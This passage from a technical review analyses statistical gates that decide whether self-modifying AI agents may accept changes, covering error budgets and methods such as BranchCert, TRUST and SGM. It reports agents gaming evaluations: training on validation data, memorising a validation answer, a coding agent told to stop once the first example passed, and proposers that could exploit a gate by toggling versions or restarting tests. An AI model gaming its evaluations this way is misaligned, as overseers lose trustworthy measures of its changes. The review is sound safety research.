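| Paired test, budget split equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes that the first rule accepted were false, but it finished with as large a true gain as REUSE. The overstatement was under half a point on a gain of 7. Greedy acceptance did no visible harm to final accuracy here. The unnecessary changes would matter more if each one added complexity or risk that the accuracy score does not measure.

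REUSE's error levels also don't easily explain its large lead over the equal split. With eight candidates per round, its formula is more lenient than the equal split only until the first acceptance or the end of the ninth round, whichever comes first.

Studies disagree on whether improvements carry over to new tasks when agents rewrite their own software. Yike Wang, Huaisheng Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that evolved harnesses generalised poorly to unseen tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line. With a similar computing budget, they also did no better than simple methods that spend more computation on each task. But *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports gains that carried over to benchmarks the system had not used for selection. Some of the largest gains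 were in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

The studies may disagree partly because they define "new" differently. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) defines self-improvement as the part of a gain that persists on unseen examples, difficulty levels and tasks, and calls the rest task fitting. A change can pass on new examples of a familiar task and still fail on a new kind of task. None of the statistical methods above covers that kind of failure, because they all assume that the test questions are a random sample of the work the system will do.

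### Why a self-modifying system may do worse

The good record of public benchmarks may be largely due to the kind of ideas researchers try. Most of these ideas, such as a different network design or training schedule, can be described briefly, and a short description has little room for facts about particular test questions. Bertran and colleagues tested this by having a model summarise each agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent given only the summary and the training data came close to or exceeded the original score for 38 of 41 strategies.

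A self-modifying agent can store much more than a short summary. Its memory and instructions may run to thousands of tokens, enough to record hints about hundreds of tasks. Bertran and colleagues give a bound on overfitting that depends on the length of the description. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound limits the error to about 20 percentage points for a 32-token summary, but gives no limit for 10,000 tokens of notes. The bound is loose even for short summaries, so the better evidence is that the summaries worked.

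Access to the test data makes a larger difference. In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation examples and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". For several datasets they also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. In 38 of the 102 versions they examined, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. When new agents tried to reproduce the validation results from 128-token summaries, they failed for all 38 overfitted versions and for 6 of the other 64, so an auditor could use reproduction as a check for overfitting.

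The conditions in that experiment were extreme, but a self-improvement loop can drift towards them. Researchers usually want a method that works on other data, and colleagues will try it there. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest has no such pressure to find changes that generalise. Many agents can read their past test runs to diagnose failures, which already gives them much of the access that the second group had.

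The test sets are often much smaller too. Bertran and colleagues used test sets of at least 5,000 examples, while Robeyns and colleagues tested their coding agent on 50 SWE-bench questions and ZayxShawn's gate used 40 questions. A score on 40 questions has about 11 times the standard error of a score on 5,000, so luck has far more influence on which changes are accepted. The encouraging results therefore apply mainly to loops with large test sets that the proposer cannot read.

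### Certifying a result on a fixed set of tasks

Wang and colleagues' BranchCert deliberately reuses tasks. It treats each round as a table with a row for each program and a column for each task, where filling in a cell means running that program on that task. It tries to determine what the full table would show without filling in every cell, and it returns one of three verdicts: a named candidate meets the requirements, no candidate does, or the budget ran out before the answer was clear.

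Wang and colleagues tested it on six recorded loops in which the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions. Each loop had eight rounds of eight candidates. They kept the 2-point margins from their test of PACE, requiring a gain on 1,500 mathematics tasks and limiting the loss on 1,500 general knowledge tasks. A full table of nine programs and 3,000 tasks has 27,000 cells.

The simplest safe method calculates the highest and lowest scores a candidate could get by assuming the best and then the worst result for every unread cell. If the incumbent solves 1,200 of the mathematics tasks, a candidate must solve 1,230, so the method can rule it out after 271 failures. A candidate that fails 20% of the time reaches 271 failures after about 1,355 tasks. The method read 39.9% of the table on average, mostly because it skipped the general knowledge tasks for candidates that had already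 failed at mathematics.

BranchCert reads the tasks in a new random order each round, drawn after the proposer has written the candidates. The tasks read so far are then a random sample of the whole set, and an e-process can determine when the sample gives enough evidence for a verdict. All eight candidates follow the same order, so the incumbent runs each task only once. This reduced the share of the table read to 23.2%. The random order is essential. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed order on another set of tables, 20.8% of the verdicts were wrong.

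The full version also uses scores from earlier rounds. If most earlier programs solved a task and the incumbent failed it, a new candidate will probably win that task, so the win is weak evidence that the candidate is unusually good. BranchCert predicts the result of each comparison before the round starts and bets only on the difference between the prediction and the result. Good predictions make these differences less variable, so BranchCert needs fewer comparisons. Poor predictions waste some runs, but the error guarantee still holds. Even when Wang and colleagues supplied predictions that were the exact opposite of the truth, BranchCert read only 5.8% more cells than it did with no predictions.

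With this addition, BranchCert read 19.4% of the table on average. Wang and colleagues replayed each of the 48 rounds with eight different reading orders, and none of the 384 verdicts was wrong. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the correct verdict was that no candidate qualified.

These verdicts remain valid when the test data is reused, because BranchCert's guarantee depends on the random reading order, which the proposer could not have known. But a verdict that is correct for the table may not hold for new tasks. In the example with 100 equal candidates, the luckiest one answered 736 of the 1,000 questions correctly. If the incumbent answered 700, BranchCert could correctly certify a gain of 3.6 percentage points on those questions, even though the gain on new questions would be zero. The certificate also applies to only one set of runs. When Wang and colleagues reran some of the same programs on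 the same tasks, about 6% of the scores changed, even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off.

To find out whether the accepted changes helped more generally, they compared each loop's first and last instructions on 500 new mathematics tasks. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on average, with a standard error of 1.9. It rose in all five loops that had accepted a change, but one of them gained 13.8 points, almost half of the total.

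A designer could build this check into the gate by screening candidates with BranchCert on the fixed tasks, then using new tasks to test only the ones it accepts. The six loops produced 384 candidates and accepted seven, so 1,000 new questions for each accepted candidate would take 7,000 questions, compared with 384,000 for testing every candidate.

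## Dividing an error budget over the whole run

Fresh questions keep each test valid, but errors still add up over hundreds of tests. To limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run, a designer can set a total error budget B and give each attempt a share of it as its level α_k.

### Choosing the levels

If the designer knows that the run will have K attempts, the simplest choice is to test each one at level B/K. With a 5% budget and 100 attempts, each test has a level of 0.05%. If the run continues past attempt 100, no budget remains and the gate has to reject every later candidate.

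A run with no fixed end needs levels that never reach zero but still add up to B. One schedule that Wu and colleagues recommend is

α_k = B / [k(k + 1)].

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly all the terms in the sum cancel, and the first K levels total B × (1 − 1/(K + 1)). This total approaches B without exceeding it. Half the budget goes to the first attempt and 90% to the first nine.

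A designer who knows K but expects the best improvements to come early can set the kth level to B/(k × H_K), where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The table gives the levels for a 5% budget.

| Schedule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/K, with K = 100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| B/(k × H_K), with K = 100 | 0.96% | 0.096% | 0.0096% |
| B/[k(k + 1)], no fixed end | 2.5% | 0.045% | 0.0005% |

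Testing at the strict late levels in the last row takes fewer extra tasks than one might expect. To find the same improvement 80% of the time, the gate needs about 2.2 times as many tasks at attempt 10 as at attempt 1, and about 3.5 times as many at attempt 100.

Statisticians call this approach alpha-spending. According to *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024), it is generally conservative, but it works no matter how strongly the test results depend on one another.

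### Why the levels bound the error of the whole run

In Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), an acceptance is false if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, so accepting a change that has no effect is also a false acceptance. Let H_k be the event that candidate k is no better, and A_k the event that the gate accepts it. The union-bound argument described earlier has three steps.

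1. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it. Whenever H_k holds, the chance of A_k given the history of the run is at most α_k.
2. Averaging over all possible histories gives P(H_k and A_k) ≤ E[α_k]. The right side is an expectation because the designer may set α_k in the light of earlier results.
3. By the union bound, the chance that H_k and A_k both occur at some attempt is at most the sum of the E[α_k]. The levels add up to at most B in every possible run, so this sum is at most B.

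With probability at least 1 − B, every accepted change is therefore a real improvement and the system's true score never falls.

Sengupta, whose agent uses a gate built on SGM, calls it an open question whether such a guarantee still holds when the agent generates its own proposals and its changes alter the tasks it meets. The proof covers proposals the agent generates, as long as each test remains valid given the history. Changes in the tasks are a gap because they can make the tests invalid.

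### Which attempts to charge

Every test must count against the error budget, even if the gate rejects the candidate, because the test could have wrongly accepted it. Suppose a gate restored the budget after each rejection and so tested every candidate at the 2.5% level until one passed. If it tested 100 borderline candidates, each with the full 2.5% chance of passing, it would have a 92% chance of accepting at least one.

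Interrupted attempts must count as well. Otherwise, an operator or the system itself could abandon any test that was going badly and start it again without using any of the error budget. Wu and colleagues require the gate to record the level as spent before it reveals any results, and they do not let a restart reset the count of attempts. If restarting after a crash did reset it, each restart would add a new 5% budget, and ten restarts could add 50 percentage points to the bound.

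Only candidates that reach the safety test use up the error budget. A proposer can discard hundreds of ideas on development data without using any of the budget, provided that the final test uses different data.

Returning a test's level to the budget after it accepts a candidate is also safe. If the candidate was a real improvement, the test could not have made a false acceptance. If it was not, the run already contains a false acceptance, and later ones can't raise the chance of at least one. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) develops a rule of this kind, called closed alpha-spending, and shows that it uniformly improves on the plain schedule with the same guarantee. In an extreme version, the gate tests every candidate at the full level B until it rejects one, and then accepts nothing more.

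Tian and Ramdas proposed saving more of the error budget by reducing it only when a candidate is really no better than the incumbent. The gate can only estimate which candidates those are from the test results, and the proof requires those results to be independent, which is hard to justify when each candidate builds on the last.

### What the budget cost in SGM's experiments

In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues compared SGM with the quick screen that let errors into 76.5% of runs on the program for approximating integrals. With a 5% budget, SGM made no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, though its true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%. It used 2,848 paired evaluations per run, 8.9 times as many as the quick screen alone.

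A third gate tested every candidate that passed the screen at the 5% level, with no error budget for the whole run. It also made no false acceptances, finished with a very slightly higher score, and used 2,634 evaluations. The experiment is good evidence for testing the candidates that pass the screen, but it gives no reason to prefer a run-level budget to a fixed level for each attempt. Under a stricter definition of a solved task, even the quick screen made no errors and all three gates reached the same score, but SGM used about three times as many evaluations as the screen.

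The budget made a visible difference in the 40-round simulations. In each setting, a strong improvement was a gain of either 0.25 or 0.10 on an artificial scale. Other candidates brought a gain of 0.05, no change, or a loss of 0.10. The table shows the settings in which earlier success did not affect later proposals.

| Strong improvement | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Improvements accepted per run | Evaluations per run | Final gain |
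|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 5,960 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 5% for the run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 7,135 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% for each test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 6,524 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 5% for the run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 6,737 | 0.031 |

The budget reduced the final gain by about 4% when strong improvements were large and by about three quarters when they were small.

To find out why, Wu and colleagues calculated the gate's power to detect an improvement of 0.10 with at most 512 observations, and the highest power any test could have with the same data.

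| Level | Power of their test | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, attempt 1 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, attempt 2 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Budget, attempt 10 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, attempt 40 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the problem is the test, which stakes 20% of its wealth on each observation. That is slightly too much for the test's wealth to tend to grow when a candidate wins only 55% of the time. A mixture of smaller and larger stakes did even worse, with 1.7% power at attempt 10. But the limit of 512 observations was the larger obstacle, because no test could have exceeded 14.6% power at that attempt under that limit. About 1,700 observations would be enough for 80% power.

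The image classifier's two candidates were tested at levels of 2.5% and 0.83% under the same schedule. The second, which the gate rejected, would also have failed at 5%. The run shows that a real training loop can install a tested change, continue from it and reject the next candidate, but two attempts are too few to measure an error rate. The revision treats the paper's older and longer training runs as exploratory, because their records do not show that valid tests supported the changes made in them.

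### Alpha-death

As the levels shrink, the gate eventually rejects almost every candidate, good or bad. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls this loss of power alpha-death. With a level of B/K, it happens abruptly after attempt K. With B/[k(k + 1)], some budget always remains, but the required evidence becomes harder and harder to reach with a fixed number of test tasks. Tian and Ramdas show in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) that, in one standard statistical model, the expected number of acceptances stays finite even if the run never ends.

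A designer can delay alpha-death by collecting more data for later tests. If the amount of data per test is fixed, the designer can usually avoid alpha-death only by accepting a weaker guarantee that lets the budget recover.

### Limiting errors within a time window

Feng and colleagues chose this kind of guarantee for medical software. Their bad approval count, the measure behind the all-versions policy described earlier, is the expected number of bad approvals in a window of the last W steps. Starting to test a candidate uses part of the error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test has left the window.

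Their simulations set a limit of 0.2 bad approvals per 15-step window. A gate that spread this limit evenly could test each update at an error level of about 1.3% indefinitely. With the same budget, the open-ended schedule's error level would fall to 0.002% by attempt 100.

The weaker guarantee allows errors to accumulate, though slowly. A limit of 0.2 per 15 steps permits an average of one bad approval every 75 steps, or about 20 in 1,500. An infinite window restores the run-level guarantee but, as Feng and colleagues note, also brings back alpha-death. The right window length depends on how long a bad version would stay in use before somebody noticed it.

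### Earning budget back

In alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine introduced, the gate earns budget by accepting candidates. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rule. With W_k for the budget left after attempt k,

W_k = W_{k−1} − α_k/(1 − α_k) if the gate rejects the candidate, and

W_k = W_{k−1} + ω if it accepts.

The reward ω can be as large as the target error rate. With a target of 5%, a typical starting budget is 4.75%. If the gate tests a candidate at 2% and rejects it, the budget falls to about 2.7%. If it then accepts the next candidate, the budget rises to 7.7%. A system that keeps finding real improvements can continue testing at useful levels, while one that finds none runs out of budget. According to *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), testing then halts.

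Alpha-investing limits a ratio of two averages, the expected number of false acceptances divided by the expected number of all acceptances plus a constant. This ratio can be much lower than the average share of a run's acceptances that are false. Suppose nine runs in ten accept 20 good changes each, and the tenth accepts only one change, a bad one. The ratio of averages is about 0.5%, but the average share is 10%. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two can be very different when results vary a lot between runs.

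The false discovery rate is the average share of discoveries that are false. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) points out that alpha-investing has no general guarantee of controlling this rate, and offers two procedures that do control it, LOND and LORD.

When the error budget grows with each success, a long series of easy improvements can make the gate too lenient. A later series of bad changes may then pass without much raising the overall share of bad changes among those accepted. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) calls this piggybacking and addresses it by giving old decisions less weight. With a discount of 0.99 per attempt, an acceptance 100 attempts ago counts only 37% as much as a new one. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) uses the same idea to prevent alpha-death in long streams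 of tests.

A proposer could also earn budget without improving anything. If the gate allows a small loss, two versions can each be an acceptable replacement for the other, and the proposer could switch between them repeatedly to collect acceptances. Feng and colleagues therefore award budget only for a new benchmark, which is an approved version that has also proved better than the previous benchmark.

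### How TRUST limits the share of bad changes

Gao and colleagues' TRUST gate (November 2026) applies these ideas to self-improving agents. It limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent worse by at least a chosen margin.

Let B_k be the budget left before attempt k, R_k the number of changes accepted so far, and ρ_k the fraction of the remaining budget to spend. Apart from an upper limit on the level, the rule is

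α_k = ρ_k × B_k × (R_k + 1),

and the attempt costs α_k/(R_k + 1). The level rises with each acceptance because one more bad change is a smaller share of a larger total. If the gate accepts a bad candidate at attempt k, the run will end with at least R_k + 1 acceptances, so this error adds at most 1/(R_k + 1) to the final share. Its expected contribution is no more than the cost of the attempt, and the costs add up to at most the budget.

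In the main experiments, the budget was 30% over 30 rounds. By default each round uses one percentage point, so the level starts at 1%, rises to 2% after one acceptance and reaches 6% after five. A language model reads each proposed change and the history of the run, and can recommend using more or less of the budget. The guarantee does not depend on the model's judgement, because the model sets the level before the test begins. The model may not help much. Gao and colleagues removed it on only one benchmark, where the final score fell from 44.9% to 43.8%, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

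The margin matters much more. TRUST accepts a candidate when there is enough evidence that it loses less than 10 percentage points, so a tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. In the first round, five wins and 35 ties are enough to pass at the 1% level. PACE's test would need at least eight wins even at the 5% level, because it requires evidence of an improvement. With a margin of zero, TRUST would need eleven wins without a loss. In a trial of that setting on one benchmark, it accepted no candidates.

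TRUST draws up to 40 tasks per test from a pool of 200, so later tests often reuse tasks. It therefore raises the standard of evidence in proportion to the chance that the next task has been used before. The main experiments assume that a candidate whose true loss is 10 points will appear to lose at least 8 on reused tasks.

### TRUST's results

Gao and colleagues tested five gates on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), reading comprehension (DROP) and programming problems (APPS). They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran each combination five times, or 30 runs per gate. They measured final performance on 300 separate tasks.

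The starting agent had deliberate weaknesses. On HotpotQA, for instance, it was instructed to answer every question with the first title shown. This left room for large early improvements, and later rounds tested whether a gate could protect them.

The table averages the published results over the six combinations. It counts every accepted change that did not raise the score as bad, which is stricter than TRUST's own definition.

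| Gate | Final gain (points) | Bad share of accepted changes | Share of improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM with a Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM with a Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST had the highest average gain, but the greedy gate did better in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate's largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST. TRUST accepted more improvements than PACE and gained 2.4 points more. The difference in their shares of bad acceptances is too small to interpret because, judging by the standard errors, only two TRUST runs and one PACE run contained any.

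SGM's poor results are weak evidence about run-level budgets, because Gao and colleagues combined a very generous budget of 50% with tests that need far more than 40 tasks. With the Hoeffding formula, a candidate had to lead by more than 32 percentage points on the first attempt and 47 on the tenth. The exact paired test that Wu and colleagues used for their image classifier is much less demanding when answers are right or wrong. At the same significance levels, it would accept three wins and no losses on the first attempt (a lead of 7.5 points on 40 tasks), or seven wins and no losses on the tenth (17.5 points).

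### What TRUST's guarantee allows

TRUST performed far better than its guarantee requires. With a 30% budget and a 10-point margin, the guarantee allows an average of 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more each, and all the others to lose slightly less than 10. Ten accepted changes that each lost 9 points would take an agent from 95% to 5% with a false evolution rate of zero. This is bio-creep with a very large margin, and TRUST doesn't prevent it because it compares each candidate only with the latest version. Gao and colleagues subtract these tolerated losses in their lower bound on the final gain.

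The definition of an error can leave out large losses. The paper illustrates the danger of greedy acceptance with a change that told a programming agent to finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem. The agent's score rose by 4 points on 40 validation tasks but fell from 75% to 67% on the 300 separate tasks. A loss of 8 points is within TRUST's margin, so accepting this change would not have counted as an error.

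The limit on the share is also an average over runs, so it would allow 70% of runs to contain no bad changes and the other 30% to contain only bad ones. Tolerated losses count as acceptances, so they raise the level for later candidates. TRUST has no equivalent of the benchmark rule for medical software, and a proposer that switched between two similar versions could make the gate steadily more lenient.

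A smaller margin would make the guarantee more meaningful, but clearing a change that has no effect takes about 100 times as many tasks with a margin of 1 point as with a margin of 10. In the experiments on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, halving the margin to 5 points also cut the average gain from 11.6 points to 4.9. Raising it to 15 left the gain unchanged, but 58% of accepted changes then failed to improve the agent.

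The correction for reused tasks is harder to defend, because the guarantee depends on its size, and Gao and colleagues have no way to estimate the right size from data. In the same experiments, the bad share was 23% with no correction and 10% with the standard one. Tripling the standard correction brought the bad share to zero but also reduced the gain to 7.1 points. With five runs per setting, these differences are uncertain.

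The bias was large in another of their experiments, where a greedy loop used the same 20 examples to write and test its changes. After ten rounds, its average score on those examples had risen by 24 points, while its score on separate tasks was 2 points below where it started. One accepted change stored a validation question with its answer. TRUST's larger pool should reduce such overfitting, but an allowance of 2 points per test would not cover the bias from a proposer that memorises answers.

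### Whether a run-level budget is worth its cost

ZayxShawn argues that a self-improving agent does not need a correction across rounds, partly because alpha-spending requires knowing the number of tests in advance. That is wrong, since B/[k(k + 1)] works for a run of any length. He also argues that such corrections are too conservative. He tried a variant of PACE that controlled the false discovery rate with decaying memory. At a 1% level, the variant missed the large planted improvement, while PACE gained 58 points. With 20 test questions instead of 40, the variant gained 41 points against PACE's 58.

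These results are evidence against that variant more than against budgets in general. An improvement of 57 points means about 23 more correct answers on 40 questions. If the candidate won 23 questions and lost none, PACE's test would accept it at any of the first 23 attempts under the open-ended schedule with a 5% budget. A budget is more likely to block small improvements, as the simulations with gains of 0.10 showed.

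His stronger argument is that testing each candidate at the 5% level already removes most of the errors that greedy acceptance makes. Wu and colleagues' simulations support this. At least 98.7% of the budget's advantage over testing each candidate at 5% came from runs whose only errors were accepting changes with no effect. Without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. At that rate, a run 100 times as long would have only about a 5% chance of accepting one, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single event.

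The simulations made harmful changes easy to catch because each one lost 0.10. A change that loses almost nothing is much more likely to pass, nearly as likely as one with no effect. About 4% of the simulated runs accepted a change with no effect, so a run 100 times as long would almost certainly accept several. If the losses are tiny and easy to reverse, a designer can reasonably accept them in return for more improvements. A run-level budget makes more sense when a small difference in the measured score can hide serious damage, such as a weakened permission check in one answer out of a thousand.

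Sengupta prefers run-level control because he treats an accepted change as irreversible. That assumption is too broad for software, where the operator can often restore an earlier version. His gate was also burdensome enough that he left it out of his main coding experiments.

A designer can make this choice separately for each measure. For example, they can test performance at a fixed level for each attempt, then give the candidates that pass a separate safety test with its own budget for the whole run. If 25 of 500 candidates pass the performance test and the designer caps the number of safety tests at 25, a 5% budget allows a level of 0.2% for each safety test, compared with 0.01% if all 500 candidates took it.

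## How long a gate can stay both safe and useful

A gate that keeps to an error budget usually becomes stricter as the run goes on, and a stricter gate rejects more good changes. Scrivens asked whether such a gate can remain useful forever. Let a_k be the probability that it accepts an unsafe candidate at attempt k, and p_k the probability that it accepts a safe one. He sets two conditions:

a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … must be finite, and

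p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … must be infinite.

When the first sum is finite, unsafe acceptances almost surely stop eventually. When the second is infinite, the expected number of safe changes the gate accepts grows without limit, as long as the proposer keeps supplying them. Scrivens treats every safe change as an improvement, so p_k is the gate's power.

### Why fixed evidence runs out

In his model, the evidence about a candidate is a measurement x, such as a test score. x follows one distribution for safe candidates and another for unsafe ones, and neither distribution changes during the run. The distributions overlap, so any result a safe candidate can produce could also come from an unsafe one. The gate accepts a candidate if its x falls in a chosen set of values.

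Some values are much more likely to come from a safe candidate than from an unsafe one. Let R(x) be the ratio of the two likelihoods. A gate that accepts only values with a high ratio gets a lot of power for little risk, but such values are rare. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, makes this precise. For any number s above 1,

p_k ≤ C × a_k^(1 − 1/s),

where C depends on the average of R(x)^s among unsafe candidates. C is the same at every attempt because the distributions do not change.

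Suppose the risk falls as a power of k, so that a_k ≤ c/k^q with q above 1. The first sum is then finite. The inequality limits p_k to a constant divided by k^(q(1 − 1/s)), and any s above q/(q − 1) makes that exponent greater than 1 (with q = 2 and s = 3, it is 4/3). The second sum is therefore finite too, so the gate cannot meet both conditions. The proof requires the average of R(x)^s to be finite for a suitable s, as it is for normal distributions.

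The limit can be severe. Suppose x is a normally distributed score, and safe candidates score on average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones, which Scrivens calls a separation of 1. A gate with a 5% budget and the open-ended schedule B/[k(k + 1)] would accept a safe candidate 17% of the time at the first attempt and 1% of the time at the tenth. Even if every candidate in an endless run were safe, the gate would accept an average of only about 0.6 candidates in total.

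Scrivens concedes an exception for rates proportional to 1/(k ln² k). Their sum is finite, but they fall too slowly for his proof to work, so he accepts that the best possible gate might meet both conditions. With normally distributed scores, it does, because the ratio of power to risk grows roughly as e^√(2 ln k), which is fast enough to make the sum of the power infinite. An appendix extends the impossibility result to distributions that change during the run and states it for every schedule with a finite sum. However, the general bound in its proof grows with the number of attempts, so the proof doesn't rule out the exception.

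### The ceiling on a finite run

Scrivens also calculates the most that a gate could accept in N attempts with a total risk of B. The best gate divides the risk equally, because each further increase in risk at one attempt buys less power than the last. For normal scores with separation Δ, the expected number of safe changes accepted is at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

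With a million attempts, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, the gate can accept only one unsafe candidate in a million. Its threshold must therefore be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Only 87 safe candidates in a million score that high, so the gate accepts at most about 87 improvements, even if every candidate is an improvement. This maximum rises slowly with the length of the run, from 9 for 100 attempts to 33 for 10,000. With a total risk of 5%, the maximum for a million attempts is about eight.

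Scrivens compares the 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate that relies on proof, assuming it can prove half of the candidates safe.

### What more evidence changes

The ceiling is low because the gate uses only one noisy score per candidate. A gate that runs candidates on tasks can usually run each one on more tasks and average the scores. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single score, so the separation grows with √n. The table applies the same formula to a million attempts with a total risk of 1.

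| Scores per candidate | Separation | Most improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 3 | 39,800 |
| 16 | 4 | 226,000 |
| 25 | 5 | 597,000 |

With 16 times the evidence, the ceiling rises about 2,600-fold, and with 25 times, it passes the figure for the proof-based gate. The gate can meet both conditions in an endless run if the number of scores per candidate grows in proportion to ln k, because it can then keep its power at 80% while its risk falls polynomially in k. The theorem does not rule this out, since it assumes a fixed limit on how well the evidence can distinguish safe candidates from unsafe ones.

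Repeating the test helps only if the scores of safe and unsafe changes overlap because of noise. A gate that judges a candidate by the size of its weight changes will get the same result every time, and an unsafe change can be as small as a safe one.

Wu and colleagues prove a related limit that depends on the evidence available. Suppose the test levels α_k add up to at most B, and no test result is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one with no effect. If a candidate with no effect would pass test k with probability at most α_k, then the actual candidate passes with probability at most C × α_k. The expected number of acceptances over all attempts is therefore at most C × B.

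If each test consists of at most n wins or losses, C is 2^n. For example, a perfect candidate is certain to win ten times in a row, while one with no effect has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. A gate limited to ten wins or losses per attempt and a 5% budget will therefore accept at most 51 changes on average, however long it runs. Scrivens's exception does not apply here, because it relied on normally distributed scores, whose likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

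For the 512 observations in Wu and colleagues' simulations, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁵², which is too large to matter in practice. They also warn against concluding that every safe system must eventually stop improving. The result does not cover gates that collect more evidence at later attempts, or budget rules whose levels have an infinite sum, such as rules that return a test's level after an acceptance.

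### What the extra evidence costs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number of paired trials that is enough to detect a true gain g at level α, with a probability of at most β of missing it:

n > (2/g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

It applies to a test with a fixed sample size, in which each trial gives a difference between −1 and 1. The table uses 80% power. The second level is a 5% budget divided equally among 100 attempts, and the last two come from the open-ended schedule.

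| True gain | Level 5% | Level 0.05% | Attempt 100 (0.000495%) | Attempt 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7,200 | 13,000 | 18,200 | 37,000 |
| 2.5 points | 28,800 | 51,900 | 72,600 | 148,000 |
| 1 point | 180,000 | 324,000 | 454,000 | 926,000 |

The number of trials a test needs grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts but with the inverse square of the gain. A test at attempt 1,000,000 needs about five times as many trials as a single test at the 5% level. A fall in the typical gain from 5 points to 2.2 also raises the number of trials about fivefold, and a real system's gains could easily shrink that much within a few dozen attempts.

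These numbers are higher than many gates need, because the formula assumes the most variable results possible. If the two versions get different results on 10% of tasks and the candidate is 5 points better, the exact paired test needs fewer than 300 tasks at the 5% level and about 1,100 at attempt 100. If a change fixes some tasks and breaks none, halving its benefit only doubles the number of tasks needed, instead of quadrupling it as the inverse-square rule predicts. For example, such a change can pass at the 5% level by fixing five tasks in the test. If it fixes one task in 100, a test of about 670 tasks gives it an 80% chance of passing.

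### Running out of room to improve

A system that already solves 70% of its tasks has room for only six gains of 5 percentage points. If it kept improving forever, nearly all of its improvements would have to be tiny, so a gate could meet Scrivens's second condition even if the changes it accepted added almost nothing to the score.

Cai and colleagues work out what happens as the score approaches its maximum. Their rule for accepting a change, described earlier, requires the gain on failed tasks to outweigh the largest change it allows on tasks that used to succeed. Let J be the incumbent's average score, Z its failure rate, δ the allowed change and ε the total measurement error. As long as the measurements stay within their error allowances, the rule cannot accept any candidate once

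J ≥ 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε.

If an agent solves 96% of its tasks and the allowed change is 0.05, the rule rejects even a perfect candidate. That candidate would gain 4 points, but the rule requires a gain of more than 0.96 × 0.05, or 4.8 points, to cover a loss that might not have happened. If each task is scored as right or wrong, the rule can accept no further changes once the agent's score reaches (1 − ε)/(1 + δ), where δ is the allowed change and ε is the total measurement error. For δ = 0.05, this ceiling is 95.2% with perfect measurement and 93.3% with a total error of 0.02.

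The ceiling comes from the rule, so an agent that reaches it may still be able to improve. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which estimates the losses a candidate actually causes and subtracts those. A candidate that fixes some of the remaining failures and breaks nothing can then pass, if the gate can measure its gain accurately enough.

Accurate testing takes more runs as the system improves, though. No candidate can gain more than the remaining gap, u = 1 − J, so the gate has to detect smaller differences as u shrinks. Cai and colleagues construct pairs of cases that are identical except that one candidate gains u/2 and the other loses u/2. A gate that accepts the better candidate at least half the time, and makes false acceptances at most 12.5% of the time, needs an average of at least Z/(10u) runs when it tests the worse one. In these cases a failed task can still earn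 partial marks, so Z can stay fixed while u shrinks.

This lower bound shows how the number of runs grows, but not how many are actually needed. With a failure rate of 20% and a gap of 0.001, it requires only 20 runs. In the design that Cai and colleagues show to be sufficient, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow as 1/u², ignoring logarithms. The total number of runs therefore grows as 1/u⁴, so halving the gap multiplies it by 16.

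### When guaranteed gains add up

A gate that works below the ceiling can offer more than an assurance that the system has not become worse. For each accepted change, Cai and colleagues calculate a guaranteed gain

G_k = τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D),

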